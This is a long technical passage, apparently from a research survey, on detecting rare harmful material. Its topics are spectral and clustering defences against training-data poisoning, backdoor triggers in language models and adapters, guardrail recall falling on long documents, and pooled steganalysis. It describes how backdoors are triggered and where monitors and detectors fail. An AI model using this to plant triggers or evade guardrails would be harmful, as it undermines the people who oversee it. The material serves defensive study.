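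The method works because a trigger predicts the attacker's label by itself. Training therefore makes the trigger prominent in the representation, which shifts the poisoned examples in a common direction. Tran and colleagues found that simpler statistics, such as the length of the representation or its position along a random direction, did not separate poisoned from clean examples well enough.

They also give a condition that guarantees separation. Let ε be the poison share within one label, D the distance between the average clean and the average poisoned representation, and σ the largest standard deviation of either group in any direction. The method is sure to separate nearly all the examples if

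D² ≥ 6σ²/ε

A short calculation confirms this for small shares. The difference between the averages adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance along the line that joins them, so the direction with the most variance has at least that much. Variation within the groups accounts for at most σ² of that variance. The squared gap between the averages in that direction is therefore at least D² − σ²/(ε(1 − ε)), which is about 5σ²/ε under the condition. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, implies that at most a share ε of either group lies further than σ/√ε from its own average. A gap above 2σ/√ε therefore separates the rest of the two groups, and the condition gives a gap of about 2.2σ/√ε.

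| Poison share within the label | Required D² | Required distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 120σ² | 11σ |
| 0.01% | 60,000σ² | 245σ |

A distance of 11 standard deviations is plausible for a feature that the network has learned to amplify, but 245 is not. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can succeed at smaller distances when the data are well behaved. Even so, if clean examples vary little in the poison's direction, the poison becomes the main source of variation only when εD² exceeds about σ². That requires a distance of 4.5σ at a share of 5% and 100σ at 0.01%. Under the theory of rare and weak signals, identifying 250 bad documents in a billion requires only about 5.5 standard deviations, but this assumes that each document already has a suspicion score, whereas the spectral method must first find the direction that provides the score.

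Labels make poison easier to detect by concentrating it in one class. If an attacker adds poisoned examples equal to 0.5% of a dataset with ten equal classes and gives them all the same label, they make up nearly 5% of that class. A pretraining corpus has no such labels, and for 250 poisoned documents among 280 million, the guarantee would require a distance of about 2,600σ.

### Clustering and SPECTRE

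Activation clustering, which Chen, Carvalho and colleagues proposed in 2018, starts from the same representations. For each label, it compresses the representations to a few dimensions and divides them into two clusters with k-means, which minimizes the squared distances between points and their cluster centers. The developer then checks whether one cluster looks poisoned, for example because it is unusually small. The developer can also train a model without the cluster and see whether that model assigns the cluster's examples to a different class.

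This method has the same difficulty when poison is rare. Separating the poison from the rest reduces the average squared distance by about εD², while cutting a bell-shaped cloud of clean examples in half across its widest direction reduces it by about 0.64σ². K-means therefore tends to find the poison only if D is greater than about 0.8σ/√ε, which is 3.6σ at a share of 5% and 80σ at 0.01%. When D is smaller, it splits the clean examples into two large groups and leaves the poison inside one of them. *ProtegoFed* reports that CUBE, another clustering defense, had a recall of 0.00 in some of its tests, meaning it caught almost none of the poison.

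SPECTRE, which Hayase and colleagues introduced in 2021, is designed to remove the variation among clean examples that hides poisoned ones. It estimates the average and spread of the clean representations with methods that limit the influence of outliers. It then rescales the data so that clean examples vary equally in every direction, and scores each example by how far it lies along the directions where extra variation remains.

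Suppose clean examples have a standard deviation of 10 in their widest direction and 1 in the poison's direction, and the poisoned examples are 20 units away along the poison's direction. If 5% of the examples are poisoned, they add 19 to the variance in that direction. This is far less than the variance of 100 in the widest direction, so the ordinary spectral method picks the widest direction instead of the poison's. Rescaling the data so that clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction makes the total variance 20 in the poison's direction and 1 in all the others.

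Rescaling does not remove the effect of dilution, because a finite sample always varies a little more in some directions by chance. If each representation has d numbers and the developer knows the clean spread exactly, a standard result about random matrices says that the poison's direction begins to stand out when the number of poisoned examples exceeds about

√(dn) / D²

where n is the size of the dataset and D is measured after rescaling. With d = 1,000 and D = 20, that is about 130 examples in a dataset of 2.8 million and 1,300 in one of 280 million. This is the square root law again. Errors in the estimated spread would raise these numbers.

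### Pooling evidence about a word or a trait

Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, pool evidence by word instead of searching for one direction in the whole dataset. They train a temporary classifier on a sample of the data with equal numbers from each class. For each example in the class the attacker is targeting, they remove one word at a time and measure how much the classifier's score for that class drops. They average each word's drop over all the examples that contain it, then delete every example in the targeted class that contains one of the most influential words. They train the final model on the remaining data.

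If a trigger word occurs only in poisoned examples, adding clean examples does not dilute its average, and the reliability of that average depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the dataset. This advantage shrinks when the trigger is an ordinary word such as "fever", which Afane and colleagues used in one of their attacks on medical classifiers, because clean examples then also contribute to the average. The procedure also cannot show that a dataset is clean, because its cutoff is a percentile and some words always exceed it. It added 19% to 32% to the training time, which is little extra computation for a small classifier.

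*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, describes a way to predict what a whole dataset will do to a chatbot's character. The researchers prompted a model to show a trait, such as flattering users, and then prompted it to show the opposite. The average difference between its internal states in the two cases gives a direction for the trait. To assess a fine-tuning dataset, they compared the answers in it with the answers that the model would have given by itself:

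predicted shift = average of (position of the dataset's answer − position of the model's answer)

Both positions are measured along the trait's direction. The predicted shift correlated strongly with the change in the trait after fine-tuning. The method also picked out some samples of real conversations that strengthened a trait but that another language model had not flagged as showing it.

Comparing each answer with the model's own answer removes much of the variation between questions, but the result is still an average. If a share ε of the answers shifts by an amount d, the average should shift by only εd. The method suits a trait whose strength follows the share of bad examples, but it is poorly suited to a backdoor, because 250 poisoned answers can have a large effect on the few prompts that contain the trigger while hardly moving the average. The developer also has to choose the trait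 in advance.

### Testing what a model has learned

Model-level tests avoid this averaging because they do not use the training data. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) demonstrates the difference with adapters, small files of additional parameters that change a model's behavior and that people share online in large numbers. Lelle trained adapters that make a 1.5-billion-parameter model detect prompt injections, which are texts meant to hijack an AI system's instructions. The poisoned examples taught the model to label an injection benign if a citation of a particular internet standard came before it.

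The test puts each of 21 phrases in front of known injections and records how often the model calls the injections benign. All the adapters in the table were trained on the same 546 clean examples.

| Poisoned examples | Poison share | Highest rate for any phrase | Average over all phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.9% | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 15 | 2.7% | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 3.5% | 0.53 | 0.09 |
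| 25 | 4.4% | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 8.4% | 1.00 | 0.32 |

The adapter trained with five poisoned examples got the same score as the clean one. That is the correct result for a test of behavior, because the model had not learned the backdoor. When Lelle used the same number and share of poisoned examples in a model with 7 billion parameters, the attack succeeded 58% of the time, so that model had learned a backdoor that a test could find.

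Clean data can still affect the result indirectly, by hiding or strengthening the behavior the model learns. But once the model has learned the behavior, the size of the training set doesn't affect a test that uses the phrase that triggers it.

Choosing which phrase to test is difficult. The list of 21 phrases included the real trigger, so the highest rate in the table is practically the attack success rate. Lelle repeated the test on 30 poisoned adapters, with 15 to 24 poisoned examples each, and four clean adapters. When the list left out the exact trigger but included other citations of the same series of standards, the test still separated all the poisoned adapters from the clean ones. After Lelle removed every such citation, one scoring method caught 25 of the 30 poisoned adapters and another caught 26. All the missed adapters had 15 to 19 poisoned examples, a range in which the backdoor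 itself was unreliable.

The test performed this well because the backdoor had spread to similar citations and, weakly, to unrelated ones. A backdoor with a longer trigger made of common words did not spread in this way, and one of the two scores then failed completely when no phrase on the list resembled the trigger. Four clean adapters are also too few to measure the false alarm rate. Even if the test wrongly flagged half of all clean adapters, all four would pass one time in 16.

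Precision falls when poisoned adapters are rare, as it does when poisoned documents are rare. If 100 of 100,000 shared adapters were poisoned, a test with 87% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 87 poisoned adapters and 999 clean ones.

### Searching for unknown triggers

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone who knows what bad behavior to look for can find an unknown trigger. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. When the trigger was present, some models stopped refusing harmful requests, some labeled them safe, and others became negative in general or about a particular person.

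The simplest search was the most successful. It tried about 24,000 tokens on roughly 150 prompts each, which takes about 3.6 million answers per model, and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behavior followed. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behavior and trigger, and in the top three in 17. The researchers had added the trigger to the list, so these figures assume that the searcher's list contains it. Searching all pairs of the same tokens would involve 576 million candidates. Methods that use the model's gradients to construct a trigger found jailbreaks, which are general-purpose strings that break a model's safeguards, but never found the planted trigger.

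Jailbreaks also caused false hits in the simple search. In one 4-billion-parameter safety classifier, 97% of random tokens made it label harmful requests safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another model of the same size, the trigger for harmful compliance ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues partly solved this problem by measuring how strongly each input engages the parameters involved in refusal. Planted triggers usually lowered this measure more than jailbreaks did, so the researchers could discard most of the false candidates. They also point out that a model that nearly any string can jailbreak is itself suspect.

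Some backdoors are triggered by a topic rather than a fixed phrase. Some models, for example, turned negative whenever a conversation concerned a particular person, which a search over tokens cannot find unless someone already suspects the subject. However, triggers based on meaning can be easier to find than their designers intended. After one model was trained on phrases that refer to Joe Biden, its backdoor also activated on references to Donald Trump and Barack Obama up to 97% of the time, so a tester could detect it with the wrong name.

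Every test of behavior also depends on what the tester regards as bad. A tester who checks only whether a model complies with harmful requests will miss an agent that uploads credentials, even if the tester happens to use the right trigger.

### Looking for traces in the weights

Defenders can compare a model's weights with those of a trusted version without guessing what behavior a backdoor produces. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) starts from the changes that fine-tuning made to the early layers. For each token in the vocabulary, the method calculates how strongly those changes affect the layers' response, then compares the result with the same calculation for several clean models. The method fails without this comparison because all fine-tuning of the same original model tends to amplify the response to the same tokens.

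In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the highest-ranked token was part of the real trigger. Khilar also used the highest score to decide whether a model had a backdoor. At first this flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, so the detector was reacting to a harmless difference in training. After Khilar rescaled the changes to a common size, the detector flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that test. The false positive rate remains very uncertain with only six clean models, because a detector that wrongly flags 30% of clean models would still flag none of the six about 12% of the time. Khilar reports that attackers who know how the method works can defeat it.

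A model's weights can retain a trace of a backdoor that no longer works. In one model, the trigger still ranked highest after further training had destroyed the backdoor. This is useful evidence for someone checking whether a supplier tampered with the model, but a false alarm for someone checking whether the model is dangerous.

Weight-based tests also transfer poorly between models. Lelle's version separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion a poisoned adapter scored higher than a clean one only 65% of the time (chance is 50%). Random differences between training runs affected the statistic more than the poison did. Khilar's models had at most about 500 million parameters. Both methods need a trusted original model for comparison, which does not exist if the poison entered during pretraining.

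If a test flags a model as backdoored, the developer has to repair or discard it. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of removing backdoors that bias a model's opinions. Both reduced the bias, but they either substantially reduced the model's general ability or required a great deal of computing.

### How rare the poison was in these tests

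Das and colleagues note that most earlier research on attacks and defenses used poison shares of 5% or lower. The shares in pretraining experiments are far below 5%.

| Method | What it examines | Poison share when tested |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, images | Whole dataset | 5% and 10% of one class |
| Spectral signatures, computer code | Whole dataset | As low as 1% |
| Lelle's test phrases | Model behavior | 0.9% to 8.4% |
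| Trigger search in ToxScreen | Model behavior | 1%, 5% and 10%, mostly 10% |
| Khilar's comparison of weights | Model weights | 12.5% |

The row for computer code comes from *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), in which every attack still succeeded 100% of the time at a share of 1%. In the largest corpus of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents would make up about 0.00009%, a share about 11,000 times smaller. To meet the spectral condition at that share, the poisoned examples would have to lie about 105 times further from the clean ones than at 1%.

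For tests of the model itself, the strength of the learned behavior matters more than this difference in share. Khilar's ordinary backdoors all worked almost every time. Lelle's results near the threshold are more relevant to an attacker with little poison, because the test missed the kind of backdoor that works only a third of the time, which may still be worth planting.

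## Experiments on finding a small harmful part in long texts and image sets

Detectors also have to find small harmful parts in material that isn't used for training. A moderation program may need to find one abusive passage in a long document, and an investigator may need to check whether a few photographs in a large folder contain hidden messages. Either can score each part separately but must then combine the scores into one decision about the whole, and that decision depends heavily on the method used to combine them.

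### Averages and maximums

Suppose a text has L parts, one of which is harmful and scores μ standard deviations above the benign average. Averaging the scores of all the parts divides that difference by L. The average also has a smaller standard deviation than a single score, by a factor of √L, so the harmful part raises the average by μ/√L of the average's standard deviations.

Taking the highest score keeps the signal intact at any length. However, every additional benign part is another chance for a false alarm. If each part has a false positive rate of f and the errors are independent, the false positive rate for a clean text is

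1 − (1 − f)^L

With f = 0.1%, the chance of wrongly flagging a clean text is about 9.5% if it has 100 parts and 63% if it has 1,000. A higher cutoff reduces false alarms but misses weaker signals. The table shows how far above the benign average each harmful part must score for a detector to catch half of the harmful texts while wrongly flagging 1% of the clean ones. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

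| Parts | Harmful parts | Shift needed, average | Shift needed, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 23 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 74 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

Taking the maximum score across all parts is far better than averaging for finding a single harmful part, but averaging is better when many parts are slightly suspicious. Spammers who pad their messages with innocent words exploit filters that add up evidence from the whole message.

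A language model that reads a whole document does something in between. Its attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, give token i a weight

weight ∝ e^(s_i / τ)

and take a weighted average. Here s_i measures how well the token matches what the head looks for, and τ is a setting called the temperature. When τ is very large, all tokens have the same weight, as in a plain average. When τ is close to zero, the best-matching token gets almost all the weight, as in a maximum. Only experiments can show where a real model falls between these extremes.

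### Guardrails and long documents

A guardrail is a model that classifies a chatbot's input or output as harmful or harmless. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 13 guardrails with 4 to 20 billion parameters. They took short harmful and harmless samples from existing safety tests and surrounded each with Wikipedia text until the document had between 256 and 32,768 words. Before adding the Wikipedia passages, they checked each one alone with a group of guardrails and discarded any that at least one guardrail flagged.

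The table shows recall for some of the 13 guardrails and the average for all of them. Two guardrails have a strict and a loose setting, and the average uses the strict one.

| Guardrail | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
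| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| Average of 13 | 76.0% | 44.9% | 25.1% |

Long documents may be difficult for reasons other than dilution, so the researchers also tested documents made up entirely of repeated harmful text. Average recall on these fell from 85.4% to 67.5% as length increased, a loss of 18 points, compared with 51 points for the diluted documents. Length alone may therefore account for about a third of the loss, partly because some models cannot handle such long inputs. At the longest length, 40% of WildGuard's outputs were unusable, and the researchers counted them as wrong.

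Recall also fell when Chen and colleagues tested six of the guardrails with filler other than encyclopedia articles. The drop was 41 points with real chatbot conversations, 35 with computer code and 33 with Chinese text. Recall also depended on position. In user prompts of 16,384 words, it was 31 points higher when the harmful text was at the beginning or end than when it was further in. In prompts of 256 words, the difference was only 7 points.

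Nine of the 13 guardrails became better at passing harmless documents as length increased, so benign text seems to push judgments toward "safe". *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025) describes the same tendency in systems that look up documents before answering. Adding benign Wikipedia documents reduced false alarms on safe requests but also caused guardrails to miss unsafe ones.

As documents got longer, Qwen3Guard not only shifted toward "safe" but also became worse at telling harmful documents from harmless ones. Between the shortest and longest documents, its recall fell from 87.9% to 33.5% and its false positive rate fell from 15.3% to 4.8%. If its scores follow bell curves, lowering the cutoff to bring the false positive rate back to 15.3% would raise recall on the longest documents to only about 59%, so the shift toward "safe" explains only part of the drop.

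Chen and colleagues looked for the cause in six guardrails by measuring attention from the token at which the model outputs its verdict. Between the shortest and longest documents, the share of attention on the harmful text fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. The harmful text's share of the words fell by a factor of 128, and a plain average would have reduced its weight by the same factor. Attention therefore prevents most of the dilution, but not enough to preserve recall. The top 5% of attention heads accounted for 28% to 52% of the attention on the harmful text.

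In documents of 8,192 words or more, hiding everything except the harmful text raised the six guardrails' recall from 47.8% to 70.2%. When the researchers hid the harmful text and left an equal amount of filler visible, the guardrails still flagged 24.0% of the documents, so some of the flags counted in the original 47.8% were probably unrelated to the harmful passage.

### Checking a long document in pieces

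A moderator can undo much of the dilution by splitting a document into pieces, running the guardrail on each, and flagging the document if the guardrail flags any piece. Chen and colleagues measured how often this method, called the maximum rule, raises false alarms. The table gives the average false positive rate of six guardrails, with the number of pieces in parentheses.

| Document length | Pieces of 64 words | Pieces of 512 words |
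|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 21.8% (4) | 14.2% (1) |
| 4,096 words | 44.3% (64) | 22.2% (8) |
| 32,768 words | 75.5% (512) | 34.9% (64) |

With 64 pieces, the false positive rate was 34.9%. It would have been nearly 100% if every piece had a false positive rate of 14.2% and errors were independent. The actual rate was probably lower because most pieces contained only Wikipedia text that guardrails had already approved, whereas the 14.2% comes from documents made up mostly or entirely of safety test samples, some of which resemble harmful requests on purpose. The increase with length corresponds to a false positive rate of about 0.4% per added 512-word piece and 0.2% per added 64-word piece. These rates would probably be higher in unscreened documents.

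Splitting a document into smaller pieces leaves less benign text around the harmful part but creates more chances for a false alarm. For the longest documents, the average F1 score was 40.2% without splitting, 76.1% with 64-word pieces, 78.1% with 256-word pieces and 77.5% with 512-word pieces. For 256-word documents, splitting slightly lowered the score.

These F1 scores are higher than they would be in ordinary use, because 58% of the test documents were harmful. Across all lengths, a version that chose the piece size by document length raised the F1 score from 64.9% to 82.0%, but it also raised the false positive rate from 16.9% to 29.4%. If only 1% of documents were harmful, splitting would still catch many more of them, but precision would be about 3% with or without it, or about 30 false alarms for each correct flag.

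Chen and colleagues also tried lowering the temperature τ in the heads that focus most on harmful text, which shifts those heads from averaging toward taking a maximum. This raised the F1 score to 76.4% and the false positive rate to 21.9%. For the longest documents, this method took 1.8 times as much processing as running the guardrail once, compared with 2.9 times for splitting. Unlike splitting, it requires access to the model's internals.

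### Estimating how much is harmful

Guardrails classify each document as a whole. Ghorbanpour and Fraser gave language models the harder task of identifying every harmful sentence in a list. They tested versions of LLaMA-3, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using sentences from collections of toxic comments, offensive language and hate speech. The lists were 600 to 6,000 tokens long, or up to 30,000 for Qwen and Mistral, and 5% to 50% of the text was harmful. They generated 128 random lists for each combination of settings.

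The dilution test used lists of 20 to 200 sentences, of which 10 to 100 were harmful. Precision and recall fell for all three models as the lists grew. Even the most diluted lists were 5% harmful, so the test does not show how the models would handle one harmful sentence among thousands.

The models still listed about the right number of sentences. When a model lists exactly as many sentences as are harmful, its precision and recall are equal, because both divide the number of correct answers by the same total. If 20 of 200 sentences are harmful and a model lists 20 but gets only 10 right, its precision and recall are both 50%. Its estimate that 10% of the 200 sentences are harmful is exactly right, but only because it listed as many harmless sentences as it missed harmful ones. That estimate could help someone who wants to know how abusive a forum is, but a moderator who deleted the listed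 sentences would remove ten harmless ones and leave ten harmful ones.

The models estimated how many sentences were harmful more accurately when they saw many sentences at once. When LLaMA-3 classified the hate speech collection one sentence at a time, it labeled 71% of the sentences hateful, although the true figure was 38%. Classifying sentences separately usually gave higher recall, so a moderator who wants to miss as little as possible may still prefer it despite the false alarms.

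Ghorbanpour and Fraser conclude that models do best when about a quarter of the text is harmful. This is true of their main measure, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless sentences, but precision and recall for the harmful sentences kept rising up to 50%, the highest share tested. The peak therefore does not mean that harmful sentences become harder to find when they make up more of the text.

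Indirectly expressed harm was harder to detect even when sentences were judged one at a time. Qwen caught 87% of explicitly offensive sentences but only 59% of indirectly offensive ones. In lists, the models generally did best when the harmful sentences came at the beginning and worst when they came at the end. But the guardrails often did well with harmful text at the end of a user's prompt, so the effect of position seems to depend on the task and the model.

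A revised version of the paper, *On the Sensitivity of Instruction-tuned LLMs to Harmful Sentences in Long Inputs* (2025), uses the newer LLaMA-3.1 and reports the same main patterns for inputs of up to 30,000 tokens. *LongGuard* adds evidence from newer models, including some from 2026, but neither study tested the largest commercial models. The wide differences between guardrails suggest that one model's results do not reliably predict another's.

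### Message size and image size

Researchers have studied similar questions for longer in steganalysis, the detection of hidden messages. The square root law predicts that larger images can safely hide more data, but less in proportion to their size. Planolles, Chaumont and Comby (2023), in *A Study on the Invariance in Security Whatever the Dimension of Images*, compared this prediction with the performance of neural networks. They cropped each photograph to several sizes, choosing areas where data would be about equally hard to hide. For each size, they adjusted the amount of hidden data until a network trained for that size was right about 76% of the time.

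The prediction in the table comes from a version of the law that allows on the order of √n log n hidden bits in n pixels. Planolles and colleagues set both columns to 0.4 bits per pixel for the smallest images.

| Image size in pixels | Predicted bits per pixel | Measured bits per pixel | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 77.0% |
| 512 × 512 | 0.225 | 0.320 | 76.4% |
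| 1,024 × 1,024 | 0.125 | 0.289 | 76.8% |

The largest images have 16 times as many pixels as the smallest. According to the law, a sender could hide five times as much data in them at the same risk, but the measured amount against these networks was 11.6 times as much. The amount grew roughly as the number of pixels to the power of 0.88, which is closer to a fixed share of the pixels (a power of 1) than to their square root (a power of 0.5).

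Planolles and colleagues conclude that the law's assumptions, such as independence between pixels, did not hold in their experiment. The results may also differ from the law because it describes the best possible detector, while a network may not use all the evidence that additional pixels provide. The experiment therefore does not show that a sender could hide this much from a better detector.

The networks trained on images of the same size as the test images, an advantage that an investigator may lack. When a modified network trained on 512 × 512 images was tested on smaller ones, it was right about 76% of the time, wrongly flagging 29% of clean images and missing 19% of hidden messages. On larger images, it was right about 77% of the time, wrongly flagging 16% and missing 31%. It thus erred toward "clean" on images larger than its training images, much as guardrails trained on short texts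 err toward "safe" on long ones.

### Pooling evidence from many images

Ker points out that an investigator who tests every picture on a seized computer will get many positive results even if the owner is innocent. Pooling the results can solve this problem, but a sender who knows the pooling method can adapt to it.

Suppose the sender uses 1% of the images' total capacity, and the detector estimates the share of each image's capacity that is used, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Spreading the message evenly raises every estimate by half a standard deviation. Filling 1% of the images completely leaves the other 99% unchanged. Both raise the average estimate by 0.01, so averaging detects them equally well. If the investigator instead counts the estimates above zero, spreading the message evenly raises the expected share from 50% to 69%, while filling a few images raises it only to 50.5%,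 because each full image counts only once.

Ker found that concentrating the message is the sender's best strategy against this counting method, and also against a likelihood-ratio test when the message is small. He tested the three pooling methods on random batches of 10, 100 and 1,000 images from a collection of 14,000. He hid data by replacing the lowest bits of pixel values, and used a standard program to estimate how much hidden data each image contained.

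Zakaria, Chaumont and Subsol (2019), in *Pooled Steganalysis in JPEG*, got the opposite result with a more modern hiding method, which concentrates changes in the parts of an image where they are hardest to detect. They compared six ways of spreading a message over sets of 2 to 200 images. The message was easiest to detect when it filled as few images as possible, and hardest when it was distributed so that each image was equally hard to tell from a clean one. Treating the whole set as one large image hid the message almost as well.

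Several differences could explain why concentration failed. When an image is filled completely, the hiding method cannot select where to put the data. The message also took up a tenth of the maximum capacity, which is not small. Zakaria and colleagues' investigator also used a more flexible pooling method, which turned a set's scores into a smoothed histogram and learned from examples which shapes indicated a hidden message.

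Error here is the average of the false positive and miss rates, so guessing gives 50%. Error was close to zero with sets of 10 or more images for the strategies that left many images empty, but only with about 100 images for the two safest strategies. Averaged over the strategies, the learned method's error was about 2 percentage points lower than the error from using the mean or maximum score. An investigator who knew the sender's strategy had an error only about 0.8 points lower than one who had trained on all six strategies.

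Near-perfect detection with 100 images is consistent with the square root law. The hidden share stayed at 0.1 bits per coefficient (the numbers that a JPEG file stores), so the total hidden data grew in proportion to the number of images. The law predicts that detection eventually becomes almost certain under these conditions, but so do many other laws. To test the square root, the researchers would have had to find how much hidden data gave the same detection error at each set size, as Planolles and colleagues did for single images.

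The investigator also had training images from the same source as the test images, with the same size, compression, hiding method and average amount of hidden data. Zakaria and colleagues trained a separate pooling method for each set size, and the sender always used one of the six strategies in the training data. A real sender may also prepare better, for example by checking images with a detector before sending them. Yousfi, Dworetzky and Fridrich study such senders in *Detector-Informed Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*. The sender's detector will inevitably differ somewhat from the investigator's.

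### Finding the sender whose images stand out

An investigator who doesn't know what clean images from a particular camera look like can compare senders with each other. Ker and Pevný (2012) did this in *Identifying a steganographer in realistic and heterogeneous data sets*, using real images from a social networking site, with up to 4,000 senders and up to 200 images each. They looked for the sender whose images, taken together, differed most from everyone else's. To measure this, they used the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated each sender is with how isolated its nearest neighbors are, so a sender with an unusual camera is less suspicious if several others have similar images.

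Ker and Pevný report that the method could detect a guilty sender who hid moderate amounts of data, even among thousands of others. It was more accurate than their earlier method, which sorted senders into clusters.

Grouping images by sender reverses much of the dilution. Suppose each of 4,000 senders has 200 images, and one sender hides data in 100 of theirs. Those 100 images make up 0.0125% of the whole collection but half of that sender's images. The advantage disappears if the sender spreads the images with hidden data over many accounts, since each account then contributes only a few.

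*The Steganographer is the Outlier* (2014), also by Ker and Pevný, addresses cases in which the investigator does not know how the sender hid the data and innocent senders naturally differ from one another. These differences are the main source of error, because the most unusual sender may simply edit photographs in an unusual way. Ranking senders by how unusual they are can still save a lot of work. If the guilty sender is among the top 40 of 4,000, an investigator has to examine only 1% of the senders, although the other 39 are innocent.

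Zakaria and colleagues note that these methods do not work when there is only one sender, because the investigator has nobody to compare that person with. They would also work poorly if many senders used the same hiding method, since the guilty senders would resemble each other and no longer stand out.

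## Measurements of live platforms and web-scraped training data

In most experiments, researchers know which items are harmful because they put them there. A company that runs a platform or trains a model on web text doesn't know this, so it has to estimate the amount of harmful material based on what people or programs can recognize.

### Random samples of views

Reviewers estimate prevalence from a random sample of views, so a post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one. Facebook explained that the estimate includes views of harmful posts whether the company detected them too late, took too long to review them, wrongly cleared them or never noticed them.

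Counts of removals are much harder to interpret. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that a rise in takedowns of hate speech can come from more hate speech, more moderation or a new policy. On Facebook, for example, Meta acted against 692 million fake accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, while its estimate of the share of daily active people who were fake rose from 4% to 5% (Meta, 2026).

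The table gives recent prevalence figures from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) and Google's violative view rate. All are shares of views.

| Platform | Type of violation | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Violent and graphic content | 0.15–0.16% (late 2025) | 0.20–0.21% (spring 2026) |
| Instagram | Violent and graphic content | 0.09–0.10% (late 2025) | 0.14–0.15% (spring 2026) |
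| Facebook | Adult nudity and sexual activity | 0.10–0.11% (late 2025) | 0.07–0.08% (spring 2026) |
| YouTube | Any rule except the one on spam | 0.63–0.72% (late 2017) | 0.08–0.09% (late 2024) |

Meta attributes the increase in violent content to world events and the decrease in nudity to language models that closed gaps in enforcement.

Measured prevalence can also change when the amount of harmful content does not. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributed to better training for reviewers and changes in their workflow. Better training had also raised the rate for violent content on Facebook a year earlier, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). YouTube's rate rose slightly in 2025 after the company tightened its rules on gambling. In March 2026, Meta announced that its next reports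 would include prevalence measured with AI tools. The decrease in nudity on Facebook appeared in the next report, so some of it may be due to the new method.

Prevalence does not measure how much harm moderators catch, because a prevalence of 0.1% could remain whether they prevented half of all harmful views or 99% of them. Meta also reports the precision of its enforcement, about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so about 9% of its actions on Facebook and 8% on Instagram were mistakes. Its earlier figure for wrongful removals, under 0.1%, is much lower because it is a share of everything people posted rather than of enforcement actions.

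### How many views a platform has to label

To estimate a prevalence p to within a relative error d, with 95% confidence, a platform needs a random sample of about

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (d² × p)

labeled views. For a prevalence of 0.05% and an error of 10% of that value,

n = 3.84 × 0.9995 / (0.01 × 0.0005) ≈ 768,000

The sample would contain about 384 harmful views, and that count determines the precision. A count of 384 typically varies by chance by about its square root, 20, or 5%, so a 95% interval extends about 10% on either side.

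| Prevalence | Labeled views needed | Harmful views among them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7,300 | 365 |
| 0.5% | 76,000 | 382 |
| 0.05% | 768,000 | 384 |
| 0.005% | 7.7 million | 384 |

If the number of harmful views stays the same while benign views increase tenfold, the platform has to label ten times as many views to estimate the harmful share with the same relative precision. The platform's total size affects the number of labels needed only if it changes that share.

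Google does not give its sample size with the YouTube figures, but if 0.63% to 0.72% is a 95% interval from a simple random sample, the sample contained about 100,000 to 160,000 labeled views.

At Pinterest, a language model labels more than a million items a day, about 100 times as many as human reviewers did, and Dobi and colleagues put the saving in cost per label at about 95%. When labels are this cheap, their accuracy can become the main problem. If the true prevalence is 0.05% and the labeler has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.05%, the measured prevalence will be about 0.095%, nearly twice the true value. A larger sample will narrow the confidence interval but won't correct this error.

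The standard correction for false positives requires an accurate estimate of the false-positive rate. Measuring a rate of 0.05% to within 10% takes another 768,000 views, all known to be benign.

### Sampling more of what looks suspicious

Platforms can reduce the number of labels by sampling suspicious content more heavily. Pinterest's enforcement models give every item a risk score. Dobi and colleagues draw each item with a probability proportional to

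views × (risk score + a small constant)

On its own, such a sample would greatly exaggerate prevalence. They therefore divide each item's contribution by P_j, its probability of being drawn:

estimated prevalence = Σ (C_j Y_j / P_j) / Σ (C_j / P_j)

The sums run over the sampled items, and C_j and Y_j again stand for an item's views and whether it breaks the policy.

A simplified example with two groups shows how much this can reduce the sample size. Suppose prevalence is 0.05%, and a classifier flags 1% of views as suspicious, including 80% of the harmful ones. Then 4% of the suspicious views are harmful, compared with about 0.01% of the rest. The most efficient sample for a 10% error has about 36,000 suspicious views and 182,000 others, a total of 218,000 instead of 768,000.

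Harmful views are about 13 times as common in this sample as in a simple random one, but the number of labels falls only by a factor of 3.5. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-risk group, where the platform finds only about 18 harmful views, each of which counts about 20 times as much in the estimate as one from the suspicious group.

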